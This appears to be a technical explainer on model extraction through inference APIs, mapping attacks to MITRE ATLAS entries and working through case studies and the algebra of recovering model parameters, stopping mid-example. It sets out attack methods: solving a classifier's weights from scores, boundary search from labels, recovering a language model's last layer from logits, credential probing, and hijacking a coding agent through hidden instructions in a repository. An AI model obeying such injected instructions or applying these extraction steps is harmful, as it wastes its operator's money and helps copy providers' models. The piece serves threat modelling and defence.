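# Model extraction through a provider's API as a residual risk under MITRE ATLAS

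## How a hosted model is reached and what can be copied from it

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its owner's computers and answers requests over a network. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the owner's permission, so companies that sell access tend to keep them private. Customers use an inference API, a network interface that accepts an input and returns the model's output, and usually pay by usage. The provider is the organisation that holds the weights and answers the queries. The client is the software that sends the queries, together with the account it uses.

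Each answer from a hosted model is a sample of its behaviour, even when its weights are secret. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model to give similar ones. This is called model extraction. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists it as "Extract AI Model" (AML.T0024.002). Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and with the provider's permission it is a common and lawful way to make a small model from a large one.

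Companies that use AI software often run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. This is a sensible defense against software that might damage or leak what is on the machine, but it does very little to prevent model extraction, as the path of a single query shows.

### The path of one query

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a codebase, proposes changes and runs commands. The company runs the agent in a container, a sandbox that gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a strict version of this setup in its guide *Securely deploying AI agents*. The container has no network connection of its own. The agent can reach the network only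 through a local channel to a proxy, a program outside the container that forwards requests only to approved addresses. In this example, the only approved address is the provider's API.

The agent composes a request, such as a function, its failing test and an instruction to fix it. The provider requires an API key, a secret string that ties the request to an account. The agent does not have the key, so the proxy adds it as the request goes out. Docker, which makes widely used container software, offers the same arrangement. The real key stays on the host machine, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder. If hidden instructions in a downloaded file take over the agent, it cannot leak the key, but it can still send requests, and the proxy will add the key to those too.

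The request then crosses the internet to the provider with the key in its header, so the provider can tell which customer sent it. Anthropic's *API overview* says that each response comes back with a unique number for the request and the identifier of the organisation that owns the key. It also describes limits on monthly spending, requests per minute and tokens per minute. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. As Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains, these limits apply to the customer organisation, whichever of its programs sends the requests.

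Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes two kinds of server that handle a request inside the provider. An API server receives the prompt, converts it into tokens and runs most of the request's logic. An inference server runs the model on specialised chips and generates the answer. Only the inference server receives the weights. Anthropic is working on a design in which the weights stay encrypted on that server until a small trusted program decrypts them and passes them to the chips. The answer returns through the API server to the proxy, and then into the container.

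Both the provider and the customer can keep copies of the exchange. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain prompts and responses, though approved customers can have their content excluded. A customer's proxy can also log the exchange, since a proxy that adds keys must be able to read the requests. That log covers only the customer's own traffic, so a provider looking for extraction needs its own logs, which can cover all customers.

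Real deployments can involve more parties between the customer and the model. *Security Model*, from the model host Cohere, distinguishes the firm that supplies the computers, the software layer that loads the model, the supplier of the weights, and the operator that combines them. A customer who buys a model through a cloud platform should find out which of these parties keeps the logs and which can cut off an account.

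The weights are at one end of the path, and the sandbox is at the other, where it separates the agent from the company's own files and network. The model's answers pass through every layer because the customer pays to receive them. Someone can therefore copy the model from its answers without opening a forbidden file or contacting a forbidden address, using only the connection that the sandbox has to leave open. An outsider trying to copy the model will use their own client anyway, on a machine without the company's sandbox.

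### Four things people call model theft

"Model theft" is a poor label for a threat model because its scope varies from list to list. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, once had an entry of that name, *LLM10*, which included copying a model through queries. Its newer entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, groups the same attack with requests that overload a service. MITRE's entry for the theft of AI intellectual property covers a stolen model however the thief obtained it. The phrase can refer to four different events, and a control that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

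Weight theft means copying the model file itself, by intrusion, through an insider, or by reading it off a device. The copy is exact and works immediately. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 misconfigured private container registries, which are stores of packaged software, open to the internet. According to MITRE's summary, those registries held over 1,000 distinct AI models that anyone could download without a password. The researchers did not report that anyone had stolen a model this way. Ordinary security measures such as access control and encryption apply to weight theft, and Anthropic is also considering a limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold decrypted weights. Such a limit suits a file that should never leave the servers, but it is less effective against copying through a model's answers, because the provider has to send those to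 users.

Model extraction copies a model's behaviour without taking the model file. A firm might open an ordinary paid account, have a hosted model write solutions to 100,000 programming exercises, and train a freely available model on the results. MITRE describes the product as a functional copy that imitates the target's behaviour and performance. In its older entry, OWASP says that queries can never reproduce a language model completely, partly because some of the collected answers will be wrong. These descriptions are compatible because a copy can be good at the tasks its maker asked about and poor at the rest, which may be enough for a buyer who only wanted those tasks.

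Attackers can use a hosted model through a stolen account without copying it. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig reported that unknown attackers had used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted language models. They checked which models each account could use, then set up a relay so that other criminals could send queries at the account holder's expense. Sysdig estimated a worst-case cost of $46,000 a day for a single model of the Claude 2 generation, which is long out of date, so the figure indicates only the scale. Cancelling the credentials ends this kind of theft, but a copy made by extraction keeps working after the provider closes the account. People using a stolen account can also extract a copy by saving the answers for training.

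An attacker can also recover training data, meaning pieces of the text or records from which the model learned. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which researchers extracted more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in query fees. Some of the output was invented, so the researchers identified the real examples with a membership inference attack, which tests whether a given item was in the training set. The recovered data included personal information, and its exposure harms the people concerned at least as much as it harms the provider. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats data reconstruction, membership inference and model extraction as separate attacks, although all three can start from the same queries.

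### A company on both sides of an API

The company with the coding agent has capped the agent's one API key at 2,000 requests a day, or 60,000 in a 30-day month. If the provider accepts batches, as Anthropic does at half price, a counter that registers each batch as one request would let through far more than the company intended. The proxy has to count each request inside a batch or refuse batches.

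The company also sells customers API access to a fraud classifier it has trained, which takes the details of a payment and returns a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The company is therefore a client of the language model's provider and also a provider itself, which has to protect the classifier's weights, issue API keys and keep logs.

As a client, the company has little to lose directly if somebody copies the language model, which belongs to another firm. But if the copying is done through the company's account, the company could be billed for the queries and held in breach of contract. As the provider of the classifier, it bears the loss itself if the model is copied. A customer who submits 50,000 payments and stores the scores has 50,000 labelled examples with which to train a rival classifier, and every one of those queries may look like normal business. The container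 around the coding agent does not prevent this kind of copying. It does help against weight theft, provided that the company keeps the classifier's weight file out of the directories that the agent can read.

### Residual risk

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE framework for choosing security controls for AI systems, defines residual risk as the part of a risk that remains once security measures are in place. An organisation can accept this risk, transfer it, ignore it, or manage it by other means, such as insurance or a contingency plan. Organisations do ignore residual risk, and one purpose of a threat model is to make sure they instead accept it knowingly, with a named person responsible.

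The company's API key is a small example of risk before controls. The key sits in a settings file that the agent can read, and a malicious instruction in a code repository could lead the agent to send it to an outsider. The outsider could then run up charges from anywhere until the company noticed or the charges reached the provider's spending limit.

The company then applies two controls, moving the key from the container to the proxy and capping use at 2,000 requests a day. The outsider can no longer obtain the key through the agent, but a hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy, up to the cap. Assuming a request costs five cents on average, the company can lose at most $100 a day this way, which is the financial part of the residual risk.

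Someone has to own the residual risk. The head of engineering, who pays for the agent from the department's budget, might decide that $100 a day is tolerable as long as a person reviews the usage report each morning, and sign the entry. The programmer who set up the proxy would be the wrong owner because they have no authority over the budget and cannot stop the project. A lower cap would reduce the risk but also stop work on busy days, and the owner has the authority to make that trade-off.

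Extraction is harder to record in this form because the amount at stake is the value of a copy rather than an invoiced sum, and because the provider runs the most important controls. The company runs those controls for the fraud classifier, but for the language model it can only record what it knows about the other firm's controls.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) gives people who write threat models a common set of names and numbers for attacks. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, an older catalogue that MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques based on observations of real attacks. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS adds what is specific to AI. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release of ATLAS, 14 link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing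 an attack on it.

A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as Exfiltration, which means getting data out. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and many techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques. Extract AI Model is a sub-technique, as the final digits of its identifier, AML.T0024.002, show. A mitigation is a measure against one or more techniques, such as a limit on how many queries a user may send. Case studies describe particular attacks step by step. MITRE marks each one as an incident, carried out by real attackers (such as the stolen-account case that Sysdig reported), or as an exercise by researchers (such as Trend Micro's survey of open registries). The distinction matters to anyone who cites a case study as evidence of how likely an attack is.

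*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits 16 organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, with contributions to a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to ATLAS. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, added AI-focused techniques too. A threat model that cites either catalogue should give the release next to the entry number, so that a later reviewer can check the wording its author relied on.

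## Which ATLAS entries describe extraction and unauthorised use

In the July 2026 release of ATLAS (MITRE ATLAS, 2026), the techniques relevant to extraction and unauthorised use sit under five of the 16 tactics. No tactic is called "model exfiltration" or "unauthorised use". Resource Development covers the accounts, tools and services that an attacker gathers beforehand. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on it. Exfiltration covers getting information out, and Impact covers the harm that follows. Stolen accounts add a sixth tactic, Initial Access, which covers an attacker's first entry into a system. A threat model that cites only Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) therefore leaves out how the attacker reached the model and what they wanted the copy for, both of which affect which controls are worth having.

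Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique a maturity label, which records how much evidence there is that it works. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means someone has shown it on a realistic system, for example in a security exercise. Realized means real attackers have used it. The label applies to the technique in general, so a Realized technique may still be unlikely against a particular company's model.

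### Ways of reaching a model

AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040, Realized) means sending queries to a model through its inference API. The definition covers "legitimate access", so it includes every customer who queries the company's fraud classifier. Because this is ordinary use, the entry belongs in a threat model only as a step towards an attack. MITRE ATLAS lists several things an attacker might do next, such as testing an attack or feeding the model misleading inputs, but the list doesn't include extraction. The extraction entry links back to this one, but a reviewer who reads only AML.T0040 could miss the connection.

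AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047, Realized) covers indirect access to a model through a product that uses it. Suppose a merchant connects its checkout page to the company's fraud classifier. A shopper whose payment is declined learns something about the model without having an account with its provider. This kind of access can be hard to distinguish from API access. In case study AML.CS0036, an attacker took a user's login token from the memory of a desktop chat application, then posed as the application to send requests to the service behind it. MITRE coded this as access through a product.

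Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044, Demonstrated) requires the attacker to know the model's architecture, its parameters and the set of categories it can output, which security researchers call white-box access. Someone who distils a model from its answers has this access to their own copy but does not learn the original's weights, so the entry fits weight theft much better. Security Arsenal, a security firm, nevertheless included AML.T0044 when it mapped the distillation of commercial language models to ATLAS.

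Valid Accounts (AML.T0012, Realized) covers the abuse of credentials for existing accounts, including API keys. A thief with the company's key and a customer with their own key both have API access, but only the thief has used AML.T0012. Opening new accounts under false names fits Establish Accounts (AML.T0021, Realized) better.

AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005, Realized) covers reseller proxies, services that sell access to a provider's API through many accounts. MITRE added the entry under Resource Development on 30 March 2026 and lists large-scale distillation as one of the proxies' uses. These services spread requests over different accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to pick out. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which MITRE cites for the entry, a reseller replaces each account the provider bans.

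The word "proxy" can mean different things in a threat model, so writing out the full term each time avoids confusion. In Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005, Demonstrated), it means a model that stands in for the target so that an attacker can experiment offline. The coding agent's proxy adds the API key to outgoing requests, and is neither a proxy model nor a reseller proxy.

### What the attacker takes

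Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024, Realized) is the parent of three sub-techniques, each of which takes something different from a model's answers:

- Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000, Feasible) is the entry for membership inference. Someone might use it to find out whether a certain person's payments helped to train the fraud classifier.
- Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001, Feasible) reconstructs training data from the confidence scores that an API returns. The fraud classifier returns a score for every payment, so the entry is relevant to it.
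- Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002, Realized) produces a working copy of the model.

A threat model should cite the sub-technique where possible. MITRE labels the parent technique Realized but rates the two privacy attacks only Feasible, so citing the parent would make them look better attested than they are. Despite its broad name, Invert AI Model has a definition that depends on confidence scores, so it does not fit a prompt that makes a language model repeat memorised text. LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057), another technique under Exfiltration, is closer to that case.

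The definition of Extract AI Model covers training a copy of a model but does not mention attacks that calculate some of the original model's parameters from its answers. Extract AI Model is still the nearest entry for those attacks, because they use the same API and target the model itself, but the threat model should specify the kind of extraction.

MITRE also repeats the definition in D3FEND, its catalogue of defensive techniques. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through the files, network traffic and other digital objects that both involve. Its *Extract AI Model* entry lists no such objects, so a tool that searches it for countermeasures will probably find none. ATLAS has its own list of mitigations, and an empty result in D3FEND does not mean that no defence exists.

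Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025, Realized) covers the theft of models and other AI artefacts by conventional methods. It applies to an intruder who downloads the classifier's weight file from a server. MITRE gives little further detail and refers readers to ATT&CK, which describes many ways of moving stolen data.

AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004, Realized) describes the resulting harm, whatever the method. Its definition also covers the theft of proprietary training data, which is expensive to collect and label. A threat model should pair this entry with the technique that led to the harm, since the entry alone doesn't indicate which control to apply.

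### One act under two entries

Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001, Demonstrated) describes almost the same act as Extract AI Model, in nearly the same words. In both, the attacker queries an API repeatedly, gathers the answers into a dataset and trains a separate model to imitate the target. MITRE puts replication under AI Attack Staging because the copy helps the attacker prepare an attack on the original, and extraction under Exfiltration because the attacker wants the copy itself, for instance to avoid paying for each query.

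Suppose a competitor and a fraud ring each open an account with the company's classifier service. Each submits 50,000 payments, stores the scores and trains a copy of the classifier, which is extraction. The competitor then puts its copy on sale, which is intellectual property theft.

The fraud ring keeps its copy private and changes the details of a fraudulent payment until the copy gives it a low score. Since the ring can see all of the copy's weights, it can search for these changes efficiently and without the company noticing. It then tries the payment on the real classifier. ATLAS calls this Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002, Demonstrated), and it works if the copy is close enough to the original that the same changes lower both scores. A final check on the real service, Verify Attack (AML.T0042, Demonstrated), may take very few queries, which makes it hard to detect. The fraud itself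 falls under Evade AI Model (AML.T0015, Realized).

The company's logs could look the same whether a competitor or a fraud ring is copying the classifier, at least until the copy is finished. When the purpose is unknown, the threat model should list both entries, because a competitor takes customers from the company, while a fraud ring takes money from the merchants who rely on the classifier. The entries' different maturity labels are weak evidence about difficulty, since the technical work is the same. The labels more likely reflect which purpose MITRE has seen in real attacks.

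The ATLAS definitions all concern "adversaries", and a customer who distils a provider's model into a smaller one with permission is not an adversary, even though their queries may look exactly like an attacker's. ATLAS has no entry for breaking a provider's terms of service. Whether a use is unauthorised depends on the contract, so the threat model should name the contract term as well as the technique.

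### Whether permitted queries count as exfiltration

The definition of the Exfiltration tactic only partly fits extraction. Its opening describes extraction well: an attacker wants to steal AI artefacts or other information about an AI system. It then covers techniques used "to steal data from your network", typically over a command and control channel, the link an intruder uses to direct a machine they have broken into. ATT&CK uses the same wording for its own Exfiltration tactic, where the usual case is an intruder sending files out of an organisation.

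If the company is the provider of the fraud classifier, a score leaves its network each time a customer submits a payment, but the company sends that score on purpose and the customer has paid for it. The customer builds the copy elsewhere from thousands of scores, so the copy was never in the company's network. The wording can fairly be read to fit if the collected scores count as the stolen data, but nothing crosses a boundary it should not have crossed.

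The wording does not fit the company as a client of the language model. The company's network never held the model's weights or any copy of them, so an attacker cannot take them from there.

A threat model should still list Extract AI Model under Exfiltration, because other readers will look for it there. But if a tool or spreadsheet records a company's defences by tactic, the company might mark Exfiltration as covered because its container can reach only one approved address. That restriction helps against AML.T0025, but extraction uses the answers that come from such an address. The spreadsheet should therefore record coverage for each technique separately, and the threat model entry should specify whose network the information leaves and that it leaves in permitted answers.

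### How MITRE codes the distillation of Claude

Case study AML.CS0056 describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, trained their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. MITRE marks it as an incident and breaks it into seven steps, numbered from S00.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Resource Development | AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005) | The companies used reseller proxies to get around Anthropic's policy of not selling access in China. |
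| S01 | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | They generated large sets of prompts designed to draw out Claude's abilities. |
| S02 | AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | They queried Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. |
| S03 | Exfiltration | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | They collected the responses and trained their own models on them. |
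| S04 | Impact | AI Intellectual Property Theft (AML.T0048.004) | They gained some of Claude's abilities for much less than the cost of developing them. |
| S05 | Impact | Societal Harm (AML.T0048.002) | Others could use the copies, which lack Claude's safeguards, for cyberattacks or surveillance. |
| S06 | Impact | User Harm (AML.T0048.003) | The copies could expose their own users to harmful outputs. |

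The companies carried out the attack by buying access, writing prompts, sending them and training on Claude's responses. They did not exploit a software flaw, take over a machine or steal Claude's weights, and the attack did not involve another customer's sandbox.

MITRE did not list opening the accounts as a separate step, although the Establish Accounts technique seems to fit, perhaps because the resellers, not the AI companies, opened them. A provider that copies the sequence into its own threat model should add that step, since account opening is one of the few points at which it can check who the customer is.

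The last two steps describe what could happen if people misuse the copies, and the case study names no one whom the copies have harmed. The Incident label therefore fits the earlier steps better than these two. The evidence for the earlier steps comes from Anthropic, which was the target of the campaigns and is the only source MITRE cites for the case. A threat model that relies on AML.CS0056 should describe it as the provider's account of an attack on itself.

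### Copied files and stolen accounts

AML.CS0058, "Google Photos AI Model Extraction", is a case of weight theft, although its title suggests extraction through an API. In this exercise, dated March 2025, researchers at the security company Skyld searched the files of the Google Photos Android app for a marker that identifies models in TensorFlow Lite, a format for running AI on phones. Some of the models were unencrypted. Others were encrypted on disk, so the researchers used Frida, a tool for observing and changing a running program, to capture them after the app had decrypted them.

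MITRE coded the search as Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007, Demonstrated) and the gathering of files as AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035, Realized). It coded the removal of the files, which led to full model access and intellectual property theft, as AML.T0025. The case also includes steps in which an attacker could use the files to fool Google's models, but the researchers did not carry these out. Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) does not appear, because the researchers did not train a copy of the model from its answers. The case is therefore not evidence for that technique, even if a reviewer finds it by searching ATLAS for "extraction".

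The Google Photos case also does not fit well with the idea of data leaving "your network". Google had sent the models to users' phones inside the app, so the researchers did not need to enter Google's network. They took files, some of which Google had tried to keep unreadable.

Two further case studies involve stolen accounts. In AML.CS0030, the operation that Sysdig reported, attackers entered systems through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found unprotected cloud credentials. They tested the credentials for access to language models by sending requests with an impossible output length of minus one token. From the type of error, they could tell whether the account had permission without generating any text. They also checked whether the account holder was logging prompts. MITRE coded the use of the credentials as Valid Accounts and ended the sequence with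 Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000, Realized), because the account holders could have to pay the bills.

AML.CS0057 concerns Storm-2139, a group that used credentials exposed in public sources to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft, which sued the group, its members built a tool to bypass the service's safety filters and sold access to it. Buyers used it to produce sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things. MITRE coded the case under Valid Accounts, API access and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054, Realized), which covers making a model ignore its safeguards. The harms are both societal and financial.

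Neither sequence includes Extract AI Model, because neither group is reported to have trained a model on the answers. The two cases also show how much the coding depends on judgement. MITRE lists Valid Accounts under Privilege Escalation in the first case and under Initial Access in the second, and the catalogue permits both because the technique belongs to both tactics. MITRE coded API access for Storm-2139 but not for the Laravel attackers, although they also sent queries to models, so a missing entry in a case study is poor evidence that the step did not occur.

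A stolen account can still be used for extraction. The MITRE ATLAS entry on AI Service Proxies describes attackers reselling access to accounts they have taken over. If someone steals the company's API key, a buyer several steps removed from the thief could use it to distil the language model, and every request would be attributed to the company. The thief's actions would fit Valid Accounts and Financial Harm, and the buyer's would fit Extract AI Model.

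An attacker may also use hidden instructions to hijack the coding agent only to waste requests. ATLAS classifies the hidden instructions as Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001, Demonstrated) and the wasted requests as Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002, Feasible). Agentic Resource Consumption is a type of Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034, Feasible), which MITRE reserves for attackers who want to cost the victim money. MITRE distinguishes Cost Harvesting from taking over computing resources for the attacker's own purposes, which is closer to what the Sysdig attackers did.

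### Old names and version numbers

Many ATLAS names now use "AI" where they once used "ML", for machine learning, and copies with the older names are still in circulation. A version held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, places AML.T0040 under a tactic labelled "ml-model-access". A copy in MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, lists the same technique as "ML Model Inference API Access". Security Arsenal's mapping also uses the old names.

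The identifiers stayed the same when the names changed. AML.T0040 still refers to access through an inference API, and AML.T0024, now "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", was previously "Exfiltration via ML Inference API". A threat model that uses the old names is out of date but still readable if it includes the identifiers. If it gives only the names, a reviewer may not find them in the current catalogue and could wrongly conclude that MITRE has removed the technique.

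MITRE has also changed how it numbers ATLAS releases. The September 2025 release, which had 15 tactics and 33 case studies, was version 5.0.0. The July 2026 release is numbered 2026.07, after the year and month. Its data file also contains the number 6.0.0, which refers to the file format but is easily mistaken for the release after 5.0.0. A threat model should cite the release as 2026.07.

A threat model based on version 5.0.0 will lack these later additions, which matter for extraction. MITRE added the sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, in October 2025. It added the entry for reseller proxies and the Claude case study in March 2026, and the Google Photos and Storm-2139 cases in June. Anyone who copies a definition or a maturity label should first check for a release later than July 2026.

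### Six scenarios classified

The entries for each scenario follow the order in which the attacker would use them.

| Scenario | ATLAS entries | Point to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A customer of the fraud classifier stores the scores for 50,000 payments and trains a rival product on them. | AML.T0040, AML.T0024.002, AML.T0048.004 | The account is the customer's own, so Valid Accounts does not apply. |
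| A fraud ring tries payments at a merchant's checkout, trains a copy of the classifier on the results and uses it to find payments that will pass. | AML.T0047, AML.T0005.001, AML.T0043.002, AML.T0015 | The ring reaches the model through a product and wants the copy as a tool for fraud. |
| An intruder downloads the classifier's weight file from a poorly secured server. | AML.T0025, AML.T0044, AML.T0048.004 | The intruder sends no queries to the model. The break-in needs an entry of its own. |
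| A thief obtains the company's API key and sells access to the language model. | AML.T0012, AML.T0040, AML.T0048.000 | AML.T0024.002 applies only if someone trains a model on the answers. |
| An AI company buys access to a language model from a reseller and trains a competing model on the answers. | AML.T0008.005, AML.T0040, AML.T0024.002, AML.T0048.004 | The provider sees the reseller's accounts and may not know who the buyer is. |
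| Hidden instructions in a repository make the coding agent send pointless requests up to its daily cap. | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0034.002 | The attacker wastes the company's money but receives no answers, so this is not extraction. |

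## What can be recovered from a model's answers

An attacker might calculate a small model's parameters, recover one layer of a language model, or train a new model on the answers. Each method needs something different from the API.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for parameters | Scores, or a very large number of labels, from a small model of known design | The model's parameters, or a set that works the same way |
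| Recovering the last layer | The scores a language model gives to possible next tokens, or a way to reconstruct them | The size of the model's internal vectors and one layer of weights |
| Distillation | Ordinary answers, and another model to train on them | A different model with some of the same abilities |

### Accuracy and fidelity

One common measure of a copied model is accuracy, which is how well it does the task. Another is fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong.

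Suppose the company's fraud classifier judges 1,000 payments and gets 950 right. One copy is just as accurate but makes its 50 mistakes on different payments. It therefore disagrees with the original on 100 payments, so its fidelity is 90%. A second copy repeats all 50 of the original's mistakes and adds 10 of its own, so its accuracy is lower, at 94%, but its fidelity is 99%.

A competitor would prefer an accurate copy because customers pay for correct answers, while a fraud ring would prefer a copy that shares the original's mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) draws the same distinction, linking accuracy to theft and fidelity to reconnaissance. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes a stricter goal, functional equivalence, in which the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Even perfect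 agreement on sample inputs cannot prove functional equivalence.

### Solving for parameters

For the simplest models, extraction takes only school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this on logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the fraud classifier were a logistic regression with two features, or input numbers. The first, x₁, is the amount of the payment in thousands of dollars. The second, x₂, is the distance from the cardholder's home in thousands of kilometres. The classifier calculates

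z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and converts z into a probability of fraud, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The company keeps the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b secret. But anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion, because z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each score therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns, and three scores are enough to solve for them.

| Amount (x₁) | Distance (x₂) | Score returned (p) | z | What the attacker learns |
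|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 | b = −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | w₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | w₂ = 3 |

The attacker can now score any payment without the company's help. A payment of $2,000 made 1,000 kilometres from home has z = 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which gives a fraud probability of 0.953. Any other three payments would also work, provided they do not lie on a straight line when plotted by amount and distance. Otherwise, the third equation would follow from the first two.

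A logistic regression with d features has d weights and one constant, so an attacker needs d + 1 scores to recover them. Across several data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

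Small neural networks took more work because their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to fit the unknowns numerically. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. The customer in the earlier example, who stored scores for 50,000 payments, has more than four times as many answers. Real payments cover the possible inputs less evenly than the random ones in the experiment, but the company should still assume that this customer could closely copy a classifier of that size.

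If the API returns only "fraud" or "not fraud", and the company blocks any payment with a score above 0.5, each answer shows only which side of the line z = 0 a payment falls on. To find the line, the attacker starts with two payments at zero distance, one of $0, which passes, and one of $5,000, which the classifier blocks. The attacker then tries $2,500, which is blocked, and $1,250, which passes, and continues to halve the gap. Ten steps locate the boundary, at $2,000, to within $5. A second search at a different distance gives another point, and the two points determine the line.

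An attacker can't recover the whole model from labels alone. If the company multiplied w₁, w₂ and b by ten, most scores would change but every label would stay the same. This matters little to the fraud ring, which only needs to know which payments pass. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using labels could match various models on over 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks using scores.

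Cryptographers have since extended the search for boundaries to deeper networks. Their usual target is a ReLU network, in which each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The boundary between two labels is made of flat pieces, and it can bend where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough of these bends can work out the neurons' weights one layer at a time. In 2025, a method presented at the Eurocrypt conference did this from labels in polynomial time, which means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found an exception for neurons that are almost always on. They rarely switch off, and finding a point where one does becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

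*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) describes the first complete attack on trained deep ReLU networks using labels alone. Earlier demonstrations had used information from inside the target or a specially constructed network. The attack copied networks that classify small images of digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random numbers, so the figure does not directly measure agreement on real images.

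Slightly larger targets require an enormous number of queries. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. A commercial API customer sending a million queries a day would need almost six years to send that many. These attacks also generally assume that the attacker knows the network's design and can submit any numbers as input.

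*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker whose copy agrees closely with the original model has not necessarily recovered its parameters. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves every answer the same, and so does doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving those coming out. The paper also calculates that a label chosen from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits. A label of fraud or not fraud therefore carries at most one bit, while a score with three decimal places can carry about ten. In the paper's experiments, copies of two classifiers for small colour photographs agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time, even with access to the target's internals that an ordinary client would not have.

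The risk to the company's classifier therefore depends heavily on its type. If it is a logistic regression with a few dozen features and returns precise scores, a customer could recover it exactly with fewer than 100 queries, and no usable query limit would prevent that. If it is a deep network, distillation is the more realistic threat.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why methods for extracting small networks do not carry over to large language models. Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount to see what happens. They are also far larger and contain components that these methods cannot handle. Carlini and colleagues instead started at the output end, with the model's last layer.

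Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of m numbers, the hidden vector h. The number m is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix of weights, W, with m columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives the logits, the raw scores for the possible next tokens:

l = Wh

If c₁, c₂ and so on are the columns of W, the same equation becomes

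l = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + … + hₘcₘ

Every logit vector is thus a weighted sum of the same m columns, whatever the prompt. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while the hidden width m is only a few thousand, so the logit vectors lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

An attacker can measure the size of that part. If they place n logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n corresponding hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and W has only m columns, so the rank of Q is at most m. It reaches m once the attacker has tried enough varied prompts, provided the model uses its full hidden width.

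A toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of two, with c₁ = (1, 0, 1, 2) and c₂ = (0, 1, 1, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible to the attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
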